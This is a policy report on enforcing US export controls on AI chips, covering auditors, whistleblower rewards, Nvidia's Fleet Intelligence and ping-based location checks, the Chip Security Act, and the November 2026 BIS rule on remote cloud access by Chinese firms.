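Executives would find it harder to pressure an outside auditor if they could not dismiss it or limit the audit's scope. The auditor could report to the independent directors or to BIS, and choose which sales to examine and when to visit. It could also have the right to suspend deliveries until the customer answered its questions. Supermicro's compliance team did put shipments on hold, but management could lift those holds.

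Still, independence would not have been enough here. Commerce Department inspectors are independent of Supermicro, and prosecutors say the defendants tried to deceive them too. Any auditor who examines only what the customer presents can be fooled. Records that the customer did not write would help, such as the shipping company's delivery notes, the data centre's electricity bills and the server maker's log of repair requests. Thousands of AI servers use a great deal of power, and some will break down. If a customer says it has installed them but its power use hasn't risen and it has never requested a repair, the auditor should find out why.

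An auditor that worked for several server makers might also notice the same buyer placing orders with each of them. But the companies would have to agree to share customer information, and they compete for those customers. An auditor that the server maker chooses and pays may also lose its contract if it keeps blocking sales. BIS could assign auditors itself and charge sellers a fee, but that would make audits slower and more expensive for honest customers too.

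Chip designers could check server makers' customers, as the manufacturer did with English's Thai buyer, but they can also have conflicts of interest. In December 2026, Nvidia disclosed an investigation into a former executive's ties to Supermicro (Bramwell, 2026, *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Report, Discloses Probe of Former Executive’s Supermicro Ties*).

### Shipping records in Operation Gatekeeper

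In Operation Gatekeeper, which led to Alan Hao Hsu's guilty plea, investigators learned a great deal by combining several companies' records. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement, sets out the evidence against another defendant, Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing technology company. Yuan allegedly joined the scheme in May 2025 and helped prepare a false story to persuade BIS to release chips it had seized.

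In one delivery described in the complaint, a Houston company scheduled a pickup of Nvidia chips from the seller's distribution centre on 14 March 2025. Shipping records show that the chips arrived at a warehouse in New York the next day. In May, a representative of the firm that ran the warehouse told agents that the firm had received them at the request of a Chinese logistics company. Financial evidence showed that the Houston company had received at least $1.5 million directly from a logistics company in Hong Kong.

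Each of these companies had only part of the information. The seller knew what was in the boxes, but its customer had lied about where they were going. The warehouse firm knew who had sent for them, but its orders typically gave only the number of pallets and their weight and dimensions. BIS could combine what the two companies knew because it could question both. Supermicro's auditors could not have demanded a shipping company's files or a customer's bank records.

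Human sources also contributed a great deal. A tip led agents to the New Jersey warehouse, and they later approached an employee of Yuan's company, who agreed to help. Fox states that the employee, who was applying for permanent residency, received neither money nor leniency in return. But agents made the first contact, and investigators can only approach people they already know about.

### Paying people to report

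The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a whistleblower programme at BIS to pay people who volunteer original information about export violations. If the information led to a qualifying BIS enforcement action, the informant would receive 10 to 30% of the penalties collected, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026), an article by a law firm that represents whistleblowers. At those rates, a tip that led to a penalty like Applied Materials' $252 million would have earned the informant $25 million to $76 million. The bill would also protect informants' identities and prohibit retaliation against them, according to Rocco, in *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

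The Senate passed an amended version without opposition on 20 May 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a similar bill in April, according to congressdocket.vercel.app's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. In June, the Senate's version was still pending in the House. Either bill will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Since 2010, US securities law has offered people who report violations 10 to 30% of the penalties collected, if their tips lead to penalties of more than $1 million. Grunewald and Fist estimate how much this programme has helped collect, but their figure includes cases the regulator might have discovered anyway, so it doesn't show how much the rewards added. Still, the rewards reach people a regulator would struggle to find. A warehouse manager or junior salesperson may be the only honest person who knows that a customer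 is lying, and may lose their job for telling anyone.

Rewards could also affect companies that BIS never visits. Halving the fine for self-reported violations is a weak incentive when a company thinks it is unlikely to be caught. If any employee could earn a large reward for reporting a violation to BIS, the company might report it first. But employees might also stop taking concerns to the compliance team, which could stop a shipment before it leaves. Some might wait for a violation to grow, since a larger penalty would mean a larger reward.

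Collecting a penalty may be difficult. An established American company can pay a large one, but a shell company in Malaysia may have nothing left by the time BIS finds it. Many of the people who see the servers leave for China also live outside the United States, where American rules against retaliation offer them little protection.

BIS would also need staff to read the tips, because its enforcement unit is already overstretched. The securities regulator received about 25,000 tips in fiscal 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people. If BIS left a good tip unread for months, the servers could be in China before anyone opened an investigation, and the informant would have risked a job without stopping the shipment.

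## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, the Chip Security Act and remote checks of chip location

Inspectors, shipping records and tips often reveal a missing chip only months after it has gone. A chip that is switched on could reveal the problem much sooner. It can identify itself over the internet, and the time its reply takes limits how far it can be from the server that contacted it. This is one kind of location verification, a term for any technical or physical way to check whether a chip is where its owner says it is.

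Until recently, such remote checks were voluntary for chip owners. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. (Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips.) On 8 December congressional negotiators published a defence bill that reportedly includes the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location check for advanced AI chips sold abroad.

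### What Fleet Intelligence records

Fleet Intelligence is mainly a maintenance tool. The operator of a data centre installs a small program, called an agent, on each server to send telemetry to a cloud service run by Nvidia. According to Nvidia (2026), the agent monitors each chip's power use, temperature, clock speed, workload, memory and errors, as well as the server's processor, disks and network. The operator sees the results on a dashboard and can get a warning when a chip overheats or starts to fail. The agent can't change the server's settings, and Nvidia has published its source code so that customers can check what it collects.

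An export inspector would care more about the inventory report. For each server, it can include the chips' serial numbers, internet addresses, city, country and coordinates, and the dates the operator enrolled and removed the server, according to Nvidia's technical documentation page *Get inventory report*. The page does not explain how the service works out the coordinates. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built a feature that uses communication delays with Nvidia's servers to estimate which country a chip is in, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*. The estimate was reportedly about as accurate as an internet address lookup (PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*). Such a lookup usually gets the country right if the user isn't trying to hide it.

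A serial number alone is weak evidence of a chip's identity, because altered software could report any number. Fleet Intelligence therefore also uses attestation, in which the chip proves its identity with a digital signature. The agent requests measurements of the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, and the chip signs them with a secret key that can be traced to Nvidia. An Nvidia server then checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the measurements match approved firmware. The service repeats this check daily, or whenever the operator requests it.

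According to Nvidia, attestation works only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The service can collect telemetry from the older H100 and H200 but can't verify their identity. This limit would apply to the 2,400 H100s that a broker displayed in a Malaysian data centre before they went to China.

Nvidia can also sign the inventory report to show that nobody has altered it since Nvidia produced it. The signature does not show that the report is complete, because the operator chooses which servers to enrol. The operator's agent also supplies the labels that group servers by site, as Nvidia's *Inventory* explains. To find missing chips, an inspector would have to check the report against the serial numbers in the server maker's delivery records. Software faults can also cause errors in the data. The release notes, Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*, show that the service once reported duplicate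 serial numbers for GB200 chips, which Nvidia has since fixed.

Nvidia and its customer both have the data, but the US government does not seem to receive it directly. Nvidia says customers can use the service to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. This suggests BIS would see a report only when it audited a customer. BIS could presumably also use its existing powers to demand the records from Nvidia, which is an American company.

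### From an optional tool to a condition of supply

Nvidia introduced the software in December 2025 as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" and said its chips had no hardware tracking, kill switches (which would let someone disable a chip remotely) or backdoors (hidden ways into a system). Nvidia had shown the location feature only in confidence and had not formally confirmed that it existed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. Smugglers can decline to install the software, which limits its use against them. If the software located a smuggled chip in China, Nvidia could not use it to switch the chip off, but might be able to work out how the chip got there (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*).

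Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available for free in about May 2026. It announced the requirement for foreign neoclouds three days before Jensen Huang testified to the Senate. By then the service covered more than 100,000 chips, according to Nvidia. For comparison, Epoch AI found public evidence of diverted or missing chips with the computing power of nearly 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. The covered chips were also the least suspicious, because their owners had agreed to the monitoring.

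The new requirement should bring in some owners who would not have agreed voluntarily. It would have applied to Megaspeed, as a Singaporean cloud company. Nvidia could then have noticed from California that chips it had sold months earlier had never come online, instead of asking to open Megaspeed's crates.

The requirement would not cover other buyers. Hao Global and Janford Realtor, the companies in two of the criminal cases, did not pose as neoclouds, and smugglers can avoid the requirement by not calling themselves neoclouds. Nvidia will also need the server makers' help to enforce it. In its description of the requirement, Nvidia gives no start date and does not say what would happen to a customer whose chips stopped reporting.

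### How a reply time limits distance

A remote check can set an upper limit on a chip's distance from a known place, because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at that place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the round-trip time sets the limit. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the signed reply in advance.

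Suppose the answer arrives after t milliseconds. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to go out and back, so it covers twice the distance d between the landmark and the chip. Nothing outruns light, so 2d can't be more than 300t km, which gives

d ≤ 150t km.

Most internet traffic goes through optical fibre, where light travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so the distance limit falls to about 100t km. The looser limit, based on the speed in a vacuum, is safer for enforcement because part of the route might not be fibre.

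If a landmark in Singapore gets a correctly signed reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore at its nearest point, so the chip can't be there. Any reply within about 13 milliseconds rules out the mainland.

A slow reply shows almost nothing about where a chip is. A chip across the strait in Malaysia might take 40 milliseconds to answer because the network is busy, the traffic takes a roundabout route or the chip is slow to sign. The reply would then show only that the chip is within 6,000 km of the landmark, an area that includes nearly all of China and every country in Southeast Asia. An operator can add delay to make a chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer, as long as the chip's key is secret and the landmark is where it is supposed to be.

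Landmarks therefore have to be fairly close to the chips they check, especially near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a landmark there would have to receive a reply in under a millisecond to confirm that a chip was still in Vietnam. Using several landmarks helps, because the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated from each one. But the method can rarely show that a chip is in a particular building. A chip moved from an approved data centre in Johor to an unapproved one in Kuala Lumpur may pass every check.

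Satellite positioning would be more precise than timing, but its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In its 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy acknowledged that timing is much less precise but judged it good enough for export controls and harder to falsify. Researchers have since demonstrated the timing method on Nvidia H100s, according to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026).

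As Avellar points out, a chip must be switched on and connected to respond to a location check, so the method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. It also can't show who is using a chip, so it would miss a Chinese company that rents chips abroad.

### CSET's comparison of the methods

The most thorough assessment of these methods so far is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They judged each method on its verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. The table gives their results and briefly describes how each method works.

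| Method | How it works | Meets all four criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit and look at the chips | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends in hardware for examination | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software lists the chips an operator has | No |
| Satellite positioning | The chip's system uses GPS signals | No |
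| Network topology | The networks around a chip indicate where it is | No |
| Ping-based verification | Landmarks time the chip's signed replies | Yes |

In his interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise said that none of the rejected methods was secure enough, and that some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. For example, a customer can stage a video inspection, and Avellar warns that it could use AI to create the footage. Fleet Intelligence looks largely like an inventory tool, so whether it would meet CSET's standard probably depends on how securely it measures location. Nvidia has not explained this in detail.

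The researchers compared the costs of the two acceptable methods by simulating more than 10 million scenarios. In each one, they estimated what a method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Ping-based checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario, probably because each inspection needs people and travel, whereas a landmark can check thousands of chips once it is running. The result depends on the range of assumptions the researchers tried.

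CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". The 2024 IAPS paper gave a more optimistic estimate of less than $1 million to set up and maintain a software system for several years. That could pay for some servers and programming, but hardly for investigating the system's alerts.

Those investigations could be the larger job. Suppose a million chips abroad have to respond to a landmark every week. If 1% don't respond because they were smuggled, and another 3% because they are broken, switched off or cut off from the internet, investigators would have to account for 40,000 chips, three-quarters of which were not smuggled. Smugglers usually move chips by the shipment, which would make the job easier. If 2,400 chips in one Malaysian building all stopped responding in the same week, investigators could start there.

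The CSET researchers expect location verification to help mainly by producing such leads and by making smugglers spend money to get around it. Feldgoise said how much those costs would deter smuggling was "unknowable". The researchers also warn that these methods have significant shortcomings that have had too little attention. They recommend keeping physical inspections to follow up leads. The two methods complement each other because an inspector can see what is in a crate, and a landmark can check a chip again after the inspector leaves.

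CSET suggests that BIS start by letting companies test different methods before it decides whether to mandate one. But CSET wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be and reporting when it isn't there. Chips pass through so many sellers that each could otherwise assume the next one was keeping track.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Republican Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a companion bill in the House. The original bill would have required location verification on advanced chips within 180 days of becoming law. Sellers would also have had to report any credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

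The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Supermicro case, which had given it new urgency (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)). The vote was 42–0, according to Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS*. In June he offered a longer version as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

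The June text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), gives the Commerce Department much more time and choice. Commerce would first study the options and report to Congress within 210 days, then propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. Each covered chip sent abroad would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether the chip has been illegally diverted. This could be a ping-based check, a periodic audit of the data centre, or a periodic statement from a US-based or otherwise reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, so it need not be anything in the chip itself. Commerce could also approve other methods and set different requirements for different regions and companies.

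Commerce may now decide whether to require reporting at all, which makes the text weaker than the 2025 bill in that respect. But if it does, companies would have to report to BIS whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time to fix any fault. The duty would no longer depend on credible evidence of diversion. This could matter more than the choice of technology, since in the Megaspeed case Nvidia blocked a customer without telling the government.

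The amendment would also let Commerce keep a register of covered chips, listing each chip's location and current end user. Commerce could demand this information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or guarding the chips. BIS may be able to do some of this without the Act. In its summary of Grunewald and Fist's paper, CNAS (2025) argues that BIS could use its existing powers to require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership.

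The wording on audits is one weakness. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a post on the March version, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so a customer could prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the broker in the Malaysian case had the same idea. The June text still uses "periodic", but Commerce could solve the problem by requiring surprise visits in its regulations.

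Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act as of 9 December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill on 8 December. The bill includes the Act and two other bills on chip exports, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days. The defence bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to both chambers for final votes (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026). The negotiators may have changed Huizenga's wording, but if they kept his deadlines and the bill becomes law in December 2026, the final rule would be due in December 2027.

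### Objections from the chip industry and China

The argument for the Act is that BIS loses track of most chips once they leave the factory. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, as saying that BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the initial export. Location checks would help because a signed reply from a chip is harder to forge than a certificate from a buyer.

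Chip companies worry most about security. Nvidia has resisted endorsing the Act, as Transformer reports, and campaigned in 2025 under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Any software that responds to outside requests over the internet gives attackers another target, and a flaw in it could affect every customer at once. However, a location check needs only a signed reply, not access to the customer's data or a way to turn the chip off.

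The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns for the bill, answers on its page *The Chip Security Act* that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. That overstates the protection. The June text provides that nothing in the section may be construed to direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a mechanism that confines a chip to one area, changes to hardware or anything that meaningfully undermines cybersecurity. This doesn't forbid Commerce from requiring them, and the same list preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers. Congress could settle the point with a direct ban, which supporters of the bill say they want anyway.

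Operators also have reason to worry about privacy. A ping-based check reveals only a chip's identity and its rough distance from a landmark, but Fleet Intelligence collects far more, including how heavily each chip is used. Nvidia could use this to learn how busy a cloud company is and perhaps how well its business is going. Foreign neoclouds may therefore give up more information to meet Nvidia's condition than the Act would require.

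The industry has also objected to the cost and burden, and the official estimates cover only part of the cost. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which analysed the committee's March version, estimated that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would finalise regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and write reports. Investigating silent chips is not among the listed tasks. The office also predicted that companies without licences would spend less than $214 million a year on supplying information. It left out what the security mechanisms would cost companies that need licences, because the law on such estimates does not treat licence conditions as mandates. The total cost to the industry could be much higher, or quite modest if Commerce accepts checks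 that companies already make.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an alternative to remote location checks, in which chips in the same installation regularly confirm one another's presence. A smuggler would have to move the whole group together to avoid an alarm. Some customers would prefer this method because it reveals less about where the chips are, but it couldn't detect the removal of an entire data centre's contents.

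Chinese officials have treated the proposals as a security threat. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged risks in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. Beijing has an obvious interest in opposing a system that would make it harder for Chinese companies to get smuggled chips, but its warnings could also influence lawful buyers elsewhere, who may not want an American agency to know where their computers are and can buy from Huawei instead. The June amendment addresses this risk by letting Commerce waive the requirements, under strict conditions, if they unduly burden American competitiveness while plenty of foreign chips are available without them.

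Some of the Act's supporters would profit from it. GeoComply, a company best known for checking that online gamblers are in places where they may legally bet, advertises its services for enforcing chip export controls in *Location verification for export controls*. With the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, it also published *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a report in favour of the Act. The report predicts that location verification would "likely be the primary monitoring technique" even though the Act allows others. GeoComply's commercial interest does not make the report wrong, and CSET reached a similar view of ping-based checks, but policymakers should be wary of a vendor's estimates of what its product costs and how well it works.

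### Who should hold the location data

If Nvidia holds the data, the system can start quickly, because Nvidia already runs the software, can recognise its own chips and has some leverage over customers who want more of them. But if the data showed that chips were missing, Nvidia might have to stop selling to a large customer, and it could no longer claim not to know if it kept selling. It may therefore prefer not to examine the data closely. A duty to report failed checks to BIS would reduce this problem, though BIS would still depend on Nvidia to define and notice a failure.

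Unlike Nvidia, BIS has no sales to lose, and it could compare the locations with licence applications, customs data and intelligence that Nvidia never sees. The Center for AI Safety reassures critics that companies, not the government, would prove where chips are. But the June amendment would let Commerce verify locations itself and keep the register. The confidentiality rules that cover licence applications would apply to the register, but a single record of the world's advanced AI chips would be a tempting target for foreign spies.

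Other governments may object more strongly to BIS holding chip location data than to Nvidia holding it. Malaysia or Singapore might accept a seller's maintenance software but not a permanent American register of their data centres. The June text covers some of these objections by requiring Commerce to explain how its rules will work in countries whose laws protect personal data or keep it within their borders. According to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, the US authorities hide trackers only in selected shipments under investigation. A register would cover every buyer, including the great majority who have done nothing wrong.

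CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results, to avoid conflicts of interest. The third party could serve several chip designers and would not lose a sale by reporting a failed check. It could also send BIS only the failed checks and keep most of the data to itself, which foreign customers might accept more easily. It would still need the designers to help it recognise genuine chips, and it would need the server makers' records to know where each chip should be.

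A third-party operator would have the same conflict of interest as a hired auditor if chip designers chose and paid it. If BIS paid, the work would compete for money with the rest of its enforcement. A fixed fee on each exported chip would avoid both problems, provided that BIS chose the operator and Nvidia could not cancel the contract. BIS would also have to decide how quickly the operator must report a chip that stops responding. The chips in the Malaysian data centre were moved out within weeks, so a quarterly report would have come too late to prevent it.

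## Cloud providers' records of who rents computing power

Checks on where chips are located miss Chinese companies that rent them abroad, and often only the cloud provider's records would reveal these customers. Until November 2026, US export rules gave providers little reason to ask who their customers were.

### Why renting a chip was not exporting it

Export controls apply to goods, software and technical know-how that pass from one country or person to another. A customer who rents a server remotely receives none of these. The customer sends data and instructions and gets back results, while the chips stay where they are. In January 2009, when cloud computing was still a small business, BIS said in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity in this way fell outside its rules. It reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on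 Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The opinion mattered much more once the chip controls began. Under the 2023 rules, a seller needed a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, but a Malaysian company could buy the same chips without one and rent them to that subsidiary. In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal described a similar deal in Indonesia, where a telecoms company had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and arranged for INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company, to use them. The deal was legal under the usual reading of the rules at the time.

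The Biden administration's last attempt to deal with the problem, the AI Diffusion Rule, put export controls on the weights of the most advanced models, which are the numbers that store what a model has learned. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that cloud providers were supposed to ask whether a customer meant to export its trained model, because they might otherwise be helping it to break the law. Faegre Drinker (2025) describes a new red flag for American providers that train a model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company and then hand over the weights. BIS never enforced the control on weights and has since removed it.

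### What a provider can see

A provider has to know who is paying, how many chips the customer has rented, of what type and for how long, or it couldn't send a bill. It usually also has login addresses, requests for technical help and a measure of the traffic in and out of the servers. From these records it can estimate the customer's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

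training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

Suppose a customer rents 2,000 H100s for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds. Each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. If the chips average 40% of their peak speed, the total is about 4 × 10^24 operations. If the provider can't measure this percentage and assumes it is between 20% and 60%, its estimate would range from about 2 to 6 × 10^24 operations, which is still precise enough to tell a large training run from a small one.

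*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers can also work out roughly what kind of job is running without reading the customer's data. A big training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between the servers and little to the outside world. A model that serves the public is busier when its users are awake and constantly exchanges small messages with them. A customer could disguise one as the other, for example by running pointless work at quiet times, but would have to pay for the extra computing time.

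Cloud providers usually can't see what their customers are computing, because customers encrypt their data and contracts often forbid the provider to look. Some customers rent "bare metal", whole machines on which the provider runs no software of its own. The provider may then see little beyond power use and network traffic. Its records might therefore show that a company trained a large model in March, but not whether the model was built to translate text or to find flaws in other people's software.

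### Banks as the model

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposes that the US government require cloud companies to check their largest customers, much as banks check theirs. Providers would verify who was renting more than a set amount of computing power, keep records and report high-risk customers. The paper points out that a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a seller can't recall a chip. By that reasoning, a government that wants some control over Chinese AI companies might prefer that they rent chips from a cooperative provider rather than buy them.

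*Governing Through the Cloud* takes the idea further by giving providers four roles: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing the rules. Providers already do much of the first two for their own reasons. The other two would require them to judge their customers' conduct, which is what banks have had the most trouble doing.

An American bank must identify each customer and, for many companies, the people who own or control them. It then watches the account for activity that is unusual for that customer. If it suspects a crime involving $5,000 or more, it generally has 30 days to file a suspicious-activity report with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial intelligence unit. The law protects the bank from being sued over the report and forbids it from telling the customer about it.

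FinCEN received about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal 2023, more than 12,000 a day. A bank that fails to report a money launderer may face a huge fine, while an unnecessary report takes only some staff time, so banks report when in doubt. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts 2011) shows that raising the fines can make the reports less useful, because banks file more of them and the important ones get lost. In a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry lobby, investigators followed up a median of 4% of reports. That figure probably understates the reports' value, since investigators can search the database without telling the bank, but it suggests that most reports lead to no further action.

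The checks also cost small banks proportionately more. GAO looked at 11 banks in 2020 and found that compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Some banks still fail to monitor transactions. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 after leaving trillions of dollars' worth unmonitored, and agreed to pay about $3 billion.

Cloud providers could avoid much of this if the duty applied only to very large rentals. At $2 an hour per chip, a customer with 1,000 H100s pays more than $17 million a year. Spending $20,000 to find out who owns that customer would add about 0.1% to the bill, and officials could read every report because there would be so few customers that large.

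Cloud companies may also have more to lose than banks by reporting a customer. A large bank has millions of customers and can easily do without one, but a neocloud may depend on a single customer. Microsoft accounted for 62% of the 2024 revenue of CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds. Microsoft is unlikely to be involved in smuggling, but a smaller provider that relied as heavily on a suspicious customer could go out of business if it reported that customer.

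### Two attempts to change the law

The United States first tried to impose bank-style checks in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a rule for American cloud companies. They would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, including the people who own or control a corporate customer, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to certify each year that they were doing this, and to report, normally within 15 days, any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

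The identity checks were based on an order that Donald Trump signed in January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, and the reports on AI training were based on Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule, which removed the basis for the AI reports. The 2021 order still stood, but the department did not adopt the identity checks.

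The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS control remote access to chips as well as their shipment. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). It had not become law by 9 December, and it is not among the three chip-export bills reportedly included in the annual defence bill. Unless Congress passes it separately, it will lapse on 3 January 2027.

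| Measure | Whose customers | Which customers | Status on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal, 2024 | US cloud companies' and their foreign resellers' | All foreign ones, with extra reports on large AI training | Not adopted |
| Remote Access Security Act | Whichever providers BIS chose to cover | Foreign users that BIS considered a risk | Passed by the House only |
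| BIS rule, November 2026 | Data centres' outside the United States | Large users with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country | In force |

### The remote access rule of November 2026

BIS acted without waiting for Congress. It released a 132-page rule on 16 November and put it into force three days later without first asking for comments, as the 2018 Act allows (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, approved of the rule, according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule, which was unusual. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote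 access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip knowing that it will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. It doesn't declare that renting out computing power is itself an export. The licence requirement depends on where the customers come from and applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States, although Johnson describes the rule as covering data centres in the embargoed countries.

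A data centre that already has its chips needs a separate licence if it later takes on a Chinese customer. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule treats this change of use as a new transfer, even if the operator had no part in the original purchase. The rule also applies to an American chip inside a foreign-made server, however small the chip's share of the server's value.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers of eight chips each. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s, which have the same peak score as H100s, to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. The Indonesian data centre's 2,300 Blackwell chips would total about seven times the threshold.

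Data centres count as one if they are linked to share work as a single system. It is less clear whether to combine the chips of two unrelated Chinese customers with 500 H100s each in one building, because BIS refers to "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another. A cautious provider would combine them.

The limit applies to computing speed, regardless of how long a customer rents the chips. A customer could rent 700 H100s for two years without reaching it and do more than five times as much computing as one that rented 3,000 for a month. A limit on total operations would be closer to BIS's stated concern, the training and running of advanced models, but providers would have to measure use instead of counting chips.

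BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a shopper or viewer sees next. This spares online retailers and social media companies, but a provider may be unable to check whether a customer is using its chips for recommendations or for something else. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, runs very large recommender systems and also develops language models. If it rents 5,000 chips for recommendations and uses 2,000 of them to train a chatbot, the provider's bills will look the same as if it had used them all for recommendations.

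The rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. The export regulations require records of the transactions to be kept for five years. BIS will decide licence applications case by case. Its summary of the rule includes no equivalent of a bank's suspicious-activity report, so a provider that turns away a suspicious customer apparently need not tell anyone.

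Only the second half of the rule, the licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, involves regular reporting. The exemption for American-owned buyers there depends on monthly reports. Stan says the exempt companies file them, whereas Morrison Foerster says whoever exports or transfers the chips does.

Data centres that were already serving large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat only to providers that want next year's chips. Comments on the rule are due by 19 January. None of these deadlines has passed, so there is no evidence yet of how well providers are complying.

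### A request for 3,000 chips

Suppose that in January 2027 a fictional Singaporean neocloud, Pandan Cloud, receives a request to rent 3,000 H200s for a year. The customer is a Singapore company with a local director, a local bank account and a parent company in Shenzhen that makes warehouse robots. The customer wants to train a model to control the robots. At $2 an hour per chip, the contract is worth about $53 million.

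Pandan first has to find out who owns the customer. The Singapore company register lists a Hong Kong holding company as the shareholder, and the Hong Kong register leads to an owner in Shenzhen, so the customer's Singapore address no longer matters. Pandan then works out the computing power. An H200 has the same score as an H100, so 3,000 H200s come to about 47 million units, four times the limit. The exemption for recommender systems doesn't cover a robot controller.

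If Pandan bought its chips in 2025, when it needed no licence, it must now apply for one itself before it opens the account. If it has not yet ordered them, the server maker needs a licence to send them to Singapore anyway, and must take account of any Chinese user it knows of, though it will know only what Pandan tells it. Either way, BIS learns the names of the renter and its parent, the number of chips and the stated purpose before any training starts, whereas two months earlier Pandan could have signed the contract without telling anyone.

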